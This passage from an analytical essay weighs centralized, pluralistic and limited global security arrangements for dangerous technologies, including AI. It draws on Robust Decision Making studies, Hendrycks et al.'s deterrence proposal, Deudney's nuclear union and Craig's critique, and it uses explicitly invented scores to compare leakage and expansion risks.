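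The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners, and concluded that the guarantee was costly. RAND's simulations showed that it would save money at almost any other level of compensation. Tracing the disagreement to a single questionable assumption was a good use of the method. Congress renewed the guarantee, and Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate. But they are describing RAND's own work, and Congress might have renewed the guarantee anyway.

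Independent evidence is scarcer. *Decision making under deep uncertainties* (Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2021) reviewed 37 studies of infrastructure planning published between 2010 and early 2020, most of them about water. Nineteen used RDM, and the others used related methods. About 80 percent of the 37 only demonstrated a method or explored it as research. The rest were for actual decision-makers or led to plans that people carried out. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich did not check whether the demonstrations later influenced anyone.

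Bonjean Stanton and Roelich found that these studies paid little attention to the organizations that would have to act on the results. Most researchers worked from outside with an organization's data, and none of the studies considered how its goals and culture would limit the available options. Researchers rarely explained why their method suited the decision. Only about a third of the documents described stakeholders helping to shape the analysis, for example by defining the problem or choosing how to measure success. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich caution that published papers leave a lot out, so some of this work may have gone unreported.

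The same gap would be serious in a study of security architectures. A simulation could rank first a common authority that inspects every laboratory on Earth, even though several major powers would never admit the inspectors. The simulation would overstate how well this option works because it assumes that countries adopt it.

The more recent *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, by Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, says that practical uptake of these methods remains limited, partly because the tools are hard to find. It lists 16 tools and 28 guides and other resources, with some bias toward water. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) says the method's effects still need more extensive evaluation. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert argues that methods of this kind could repair the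 broken conversation between experts, decision-makers and the public, which is a reasonable hope but is not evidence that they have done so.

No study appears to have compared decisions made with and without RDM over several decades. Such a comparison would be difficult because a robust plan should do acceptably in many futures, but only one of them happens. A single outcome, good or bad, would not prove whether the plan was a sound choice. Researchers would need many similar decisions, such as water plans in hundreds of cities, and would have to wait for the results. Even the early California plan was meant to run until 2030, so its final outcome is not yet known.

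### Proposals to use simulation for AI governance

Some people who work on AI governance want to use these methods. One idea is to simulate AI developers, regulators, governments and the public as separate actors with their own goals. Analysts would vary quantities such as the speed of AI progress, the number of secret laboratories and the computing power that a very capable system needs. They would test packages of policies, such as audits, licenses and monitoring of the chip supply, on several outcomes, including safety, economic effects and public trust. A computer would search for packages that can't do better on one outcome without doing worse on another, and analysts would retest those in tens of thousands of futures.

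Research institutes could also share an open model and adapt it for their own plans. It would include sudden shocks, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and the many ways chip factories and governments might respond. The institutes could then prepare for events they would otherwise dismiss as unlikely. But if they all relied on the same model, they would tend to make the same mistakes, whereas today their errors are at least partly independent.

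These research plans have not yet produced any simulation results. They also face the difficulty Robalino and Lempert had with learning, since nobody has good data on how a government or a company would behave in a rapid AI transition. A model with hundreds of interacting actors can look much more realistic than the four quantities above and still be based on guesses. But even a rough model could help if it showed that a popular policy fails under conditions its supporters consider plausible.

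A search found no full RDM analysis of the choice between C, P and limited central control (H). The closest work covers parts of the problem, such as how spending affects the offense-defense balance or how two states decide whether to fight. A full analysis would have to connect those parts and let the architecture affect the balance, for example by making *N*, *a* and *s* depend on whether rivals develop new weapons under P or an authority neglects its defenses under C. It would also have to model the risk under H separately, because the limited authority might fail to stop an attack or might seize powers it was supposed to leave to others.

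## Designing limited central control to work in both worlds

Limited central control (H) has done well under several decision rules largely because its starting scores were good, at 35 in an offense-dominant world (O) and 80 in a defense-dominant one (D). Those scores assume an authority strong enough to suppress a few weapons but too weak to take over everything else. Several writers have proposed arrangements that come close to this, and their proposals show what H would need to justify its scores.

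### Choosing what to restrict

One simple rule is to spread technologies that favor defenders and restrict those that favor attackers and could cause a catastrophe. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose this rule for dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and destructive uses, and apply it to AI. They think AI often favors attackers in biology, where a pathogen can spread before anyone has a cure, and in critical infrastructure, where operators may leave software flaws open for years. They therefore want to keep AI systems that can design weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and small hostile states.

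The rule works only if somebody classifies each technology correctly before it spreads. This is hard for a technology such as an AI that finds software flaws, which helps both the engineers who fix them and the saboteurs who exploit them. Officials can later lift a restriction on a harmless technology, but they can't recall a dangerous one once it has spread, so they have a reason to restrict too much.

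The right classification also depends on what else people have invented. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls a cheap, simple method of causing a catastrophe a "recipe for ruin". Some recipes are dangerous only if the defense comes too late. Long-range missiles, for example, would be less dangerous if an effective missile shield had come before many countries had them. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if it is extremely hard to defend against, no matter what other technologies exist. The only protection may then be to suppress the research that leads to it. H's authority would have to control the dominant recipes, and better defenses could deal with the rest.

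Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up those defenses. His program, set out in *d/acc* (2025), favors technologies that make defense easier without giving more power to central authorities. He thinks the two aims belong together because free and decentralized societies do best when defense is easy. When defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. The forum essay *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* gives an example from cybersecurity, where society can give security professionals the best AI tools to fix flaws before attackers exploit them, rather than try to regulate AI-assisted attacks out of existence.

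On its own, Buterin's program is a form of pluralistic security (P), and a single dominant recipe would defeat it. It also needs funding, since Nielsen warns that markets won't supply some kinds of safety and may even work against them. But the program could make H easier to run by leaving the authority fewer technologies to control.

### Making attacks unprofitable

Another approach keeps power dispersed and relies on catching and punishing attackers. Suppose an attacker gains *G* by getting away with an attack and loses *L* if the defenders catch them, which happens with probability *q*. The attack has a negative expected value for the attacker if *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*G*, which means *q* is greater than *G* / (*G* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *G*, catching just over 10 percent of attackers is enough.

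Large plots are easier to detect because more people can give them away. If each participant has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing the plot, a group of 100 has an 87 percent chance of exposure and a group of five only about 10 percent. Deterrence therefore works best against states and other large organizations, and badly against small groups from Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, for whom *L* is close to zero. Defenders also have to catch attackers while they are still preparing, since a successful attack might leave nobody to punish them.

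Hendrycks and his colleagues want great powers to deter one another in a similar way. If one state tries to build an AI that could dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The rivals might start by spying and secretly corrupting the training process, then attack the cooling or power supply, and in extreme cases fire missiles at the data center. Hendrycks and his colleagues think this threat already exists, because large data centers are hard to hide or protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as an ordinary one.

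This arrangement depends on sabotage staying easy. Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centers, as the 1972 treaty on missile defense kept both superpowers vulnerable. If defense has the advantage at maturity, the threat of sabotage no longer works as a deterrent. The arrangement also has no common authority, so it is closer to P than to H. Its designers don't expect the standoff to last for decades, so it is at best a way to get safely to something more permanent.

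### A narrow authority with divided control

The political scientist Daniel Deudney has proposed something much closer to H. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, describes a union of states that controls nuclear weapons without becoming a world government. Neither the members nor the union would keep weapons ready for use. The main parts of the plan are:

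- The union counts all the world's plutonium and enriched uranium, and its members stop producing plutonium and enrich less uranium.
- Members dismantle their weapons but keep the means to rebuild them, at similar, heavily protected sites that they all monitor.
- Laboratories are open, and states publish the results of weapons tests or carry them out jointly.
- More than one authority has to agree before anyone can use a weapon, and courts can try national leaders personally for breaking the rules.
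- Any member can leave.

In an interview with Deudney, the political scientist Luis Cabrera mentions an earlier version in which a global agency would control part of the launch codes. Deudney also suggests that the union might occasionally set off a bomb in a remote place, with the responsible leaders as close as is safe, so that they don't forget what they are in charge of.

The plan relies on a bottleneck. All the world's weapons-usable uranium and plutonium would roughly fill a high school gymnasium, and its radiation helps inspectors find it. Other dangerous technologies are harder to control:

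| Technology | Scarce input | How easily inspectors can watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Fairly easily, because there is little of it and it gives off radiation |
| Advanced AI | Specialized chips | Fairly easily while training needs large data centers |
| Engineered pathogens | Nothing comparable | With difficulty, because pathogens copy themselves and ordinary laboratories use similar equipment |
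| Bostrom's "easy nukes" | None | Hardly at all, because everyone has glass, metal and batteries |

For AI, Hendrycks and his colleagues propose licensing chip sales, checking inventories and putting tamper-evident cameras in data centers. Chips could also determine their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers and shut down if someone moved them to the wrong country. Hendrycks and his colleagues don't claim that these measures would stop all smuggling. The measures would also become less effective as people learned to train dangerous systems with fewer chips.

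### Leakage and expansion

H can fail in two ways. The controlled technology may *leak* to people outside the authority's control, or the authority may *expand* beyond its mandate. Let *f* be the chance of a leak and *g* the chance of expansion. The score of 35 already allows for some successful attacks, so *f* is the chance that control breaks down altogether.

If control breaks down in O, H is as bad as P, which scores 10 there, so H's average score in O is 35(1 − *f*) + 10*f*, or 35 − 25*f*. If the authority expands in D, H is as bad as centralized security (C), which scores 55 there, so H's average score in D is 80 − 25*g*. When the options are C, P and H, H's regret is 10 + 25*f* in O and 15 + 25*g* in D. The table shows the results of applying minimax regret and a floor of 30 for some invented values of *f* and *g*.

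| *f* | *g* | H in O | H in D | Largest regret | At least 30 in both worlds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35 | 80 | 15 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 30 | 75 | 20 | Yes, just |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 22.5 | 75 | 22.5 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 75 | 32.5 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 30 | 57.5 | 37.5 | Yes, just |

P's largest regret is 35, so H is the minimax-regret choice unless a leak is certain or *g* is at least 0.8. But H falls below the floor once *f* is above 0.2, however small *g* is.

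The two rules differ so much because minimax regret compares H with its rivals, while meeting the floor depends only on H's own performance. A leak makes H as bad as P in O but never worse, so it can't raise H's regret there above P's. Even with *f* at 0.9, when H has only about a 13 percent chance of avoiding devastation in O, minimax regret picks H because P's chance is 10 percent. H also starts only 5 points above the floor.

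They also differ on which failure matters more. Expansion can't push H below a floor of 30, because even C scores 55 in D. Under minimax regret, H can tolerate slightly less expansion than leakage. If *g* is zero, H's largest regret stays at 15 points, in D, for any leak probability up to 0.2.

H can tolerate much less failure when options are judged by expected score than by minimax regret. Without failures, and leaving out the permanent halt (X), H has the highest expected score when the probability of O is between 0.375 and 0.714. If *f* and *g* are both 0.2, that range shrinks to between 0.5 and about 0.57. If both are above about 0.25, H is not the best option at any probability of O.

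H's success under minimax regret also depends on averaging over leaks and expansion. Someone who can't estimate *f* and *g* could instead treat a leak in O and an expansion in D as separate worlds. H's regret would be 35 in the first and 40 in the second, so its largest regret would equal C's, and minimax regret would pick P. Anyone who uses the rule to defend H therefore has to accept that *f* and *g* are probabilities, even if they know them only roughly.

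The formula for D may also overstate H's score. An authority that breaks its legal limits is probably worse than one that people set up deliberately, with safeguards. If expansion always led to a permanent tyranny worth 0, H would score 80(1 − *g*) in D and would no longer be the minimax regret choice once *g* exceeded 0.25. H's score in O would also fall, and even without leaks it would be below the floor of 30 once *g* exceeded about 0.14.

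### The argument that no stable middle exists

In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, the historian Campbell Craig thinks a limited authority would either fail or turn into a world state. He bases this partly on the first attempt to control nuclear weapons internationally. In early 1946, a report for the American government proposed gradually handing atomic materials and facilities over to a United Nations commission, with inspections everywhere. The United States would have largely run the system and kept its bombs until the system was working. President Truman still dropped the idea, because the Soviet Union might secretly build a bomb. The American military chiefs said even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not good enough.

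The United States then offered a stricter version, the Baruch Plan, under which the Security Council could punish violators and no country could veto the punishment. Stalin already had an atomic project, and the Americans knew it, so accepting would have invited action against his own country. He also saw that the Americans would control the inspectors. Craig concludes that countries will give up such weapons only if they are certain that everyone else has done so. Because a few nuclear missiles are decisive and easy to hide, only a world state with a monopoly on them could provide that certainty.

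The argument is even stronger for weapons that are easier to make. A nuclear program needs large facilities, but making a pathogen might take only a room and a few people. To find every such room, the authority has to watch individuals in every country, including countries whose governments object. To overrule the most powerful of those governments, it needs more force than that government has. It then has all the information and force of C, and only its own rules limit it.

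*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* adds that policing becomes more invasive and less effective as weapons get cheaper, and that a central authority would probably need to screen some uses of robotics, AI research, biology, engineering and materials science. This screening would cover much of a modern economy, although H was supposed to control only a few technologies.

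A union that people can leave may also be unstable. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) summarizes the political scientist Alexander Wendt's prediction that a world state will emerge, perhaps within 200 years. One of his reasons is that looser arrangements can't stop their members from leaving, so nobody's rights are secure under them.

If Craig is right, the authority can make leaks less likely only by making expansion more likely. Suppose the trade-off is one for one, so that *f* and *g* always add up to 1. H's largest regret is then lowest, at 25, when *f* is 0.6 and *g* is 0.4, so H would still beat P under minimax regret. But H would score only 20 in O and 70 in D, which misses the floor of 30 and gives an average of 45, lower than C's 50 or P's 52.5. H can therefore be the minimax-regret choice even if no stable middle exists.

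### Replies to Craig

Deudney's best-known reply is that a world authority would have no foreign enemies, so it could do without the armies and secrecy of an ordinary state. This is not very convincing because, as Craig points out, any country that secretly kept a few bombs would be a mortal enemy, and the authority would need the power to deal with it.

The recessed deterrent is a better answer because it reduces the need for certainty. In 1946, the Americans feared giving up the bomb and then finding that the Soviet Union had one. In Deudney's plan, members could rebuild their weapons at protected sites, so a cheater would gain a head start but could still face retaliation. A 99 percent guarantee might then be good enough for states, though it would not be enough against people who want to use a weapon regardless of the consequences to themselves.

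Dividing control can also reduce both kinds of failure at once. Suppose five governments vote on any use of force by the authority. Each has an independent 20 percent chance of supporting an abuse of power, and the same chance of refusing to act when force is necessary. (These figures are invented too.)

| Votes needed to use force | Chance of an abuse | Chance of failing to act when necessary |
|---|---|---|
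| 1 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

A single government would have a 20 percent chance of each failure, and majority voting lowers both chances. Requiring unanimity would make abuse very unlikely but often leave the authority paralyzed. If these votes were the only source of failure, majority voting would give H about 34 in O and 79 in D. The benefit depends on the governments voting independently. If all five always voted the same way, both chances would return to 20 percent and H would only just reach the floor of 30.

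A shorter list of controlled technologies would help too. If each one has an independent 5 percent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 19 percent with four technologies and 23 percent with five, so the authority could control no more than four without falling below the floor. Buterin's program would shorten the list by one for each weapon it made harmless.

Craig's argument about distrust also counts against C. Countries that would not trust a limited agency in 1946 had even more reason to distrust a world state, and Craig says neither superpower would submit to a state it couldn't control. He hopes that fear of nuclear war will eventually persuade the great powers to compromise. If they can compromise on a world state, they might also agree on something weaker.

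These replies work fairly well for weapons that need a scarce and visible input. They don't work for a pathogen that anyone can make in a spare room, because neither retaliation nor careful voting helps the authority find whoever is making it. If the worst weapons are like that pathogen, H will probably end up as P or C, and 35 is too high a score for it in O.

### Evidence about leaks

To keep *f* at or below 0.2 for a century, the annual chance of a breakdown must be no more than about 0.22 percent. To keep it there for a thousand years, the annual chance must be ten times smaller. The nuclear record can't show that control is anywhere near this reliable. No terrorist group has exploded a nuclear weapon in the 81 years since 1945. But if the chance had been 3.6 percent a year, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of no such explosion in that time, and at that rate *f* would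 be about 0.97 over a century.

The record is worse for states. The number with nuclear weapons has grown from one to nine. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the main treaty against their spread, and it tested a bomb in 2006. A union that any member can leave runs the same risk. But an authority has less to police when most countries want the rules to work. Deudney notes that many countries could build nuclear weapons with reasonable effort but have chosen not to, and that several have given up weapons or weapons programs.

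Biology gives more cause for concern. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret program after signing it. According to Jebari and Adler, the program could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. This suggests that *f* is high without inspections, even for a program that employs many people. The Soviet case also suggests that H could prevent some leaks by ending the rivalry that leads states to build such weapons. Jebari and Adler expect world governance to reduce that rivalry, whether as a loose union or a world state. But they are mainly concerned with extinction, which they think terrorist attacks are unlikely to cause, so their argument gives less support to the idea that H could stop small attackers.

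### Evidence about expansion

International arms control has so far been more likely to shrink than to expand. Deudney describes how the agreements that ended the Cold War began to break down around the turn of the century, with the United States withdrawing from several of them. But none of these arrangements had an army, so we can infer little from them about what an authority with military force would do.

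National governments are a less comforting comparison. Deudney argues that nuclear weapons have made the states that own them more secretive and less accountable to voters, and that measures to keep such weapons from terrorists have eroded individual rights. The American federal government, whose divided powers are one of his models, has grown from spending about 2 or 3 percent of national income before the First World War to more than 20 percent now, without becoming a tyranny. If H's authority also expanded without becoming tyrannical, *g* would be high but expansion would be less harmful than the table assumes.

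Leakage is easier to study than expansion because people can test for it by hiding harmless samples and counting how many the inspectors find. Inspectors who normally miss more than one in 20 would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding all of 59 samples, so a perfect result would suggest that they miss fewer than that. Nobody can test in the same way whether an authority would seize power, because an authority that is too weak to do so hasn't had the opportunity.

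It therefore makes sense to begin with inspectors who have no force of their own, measure how much they miss, and give them more power only where the leaks are serious. But this takes time, and in an offense-dominant world the first serious leak could do so much damage that there is no chance to strengthen the inspectors afterward.
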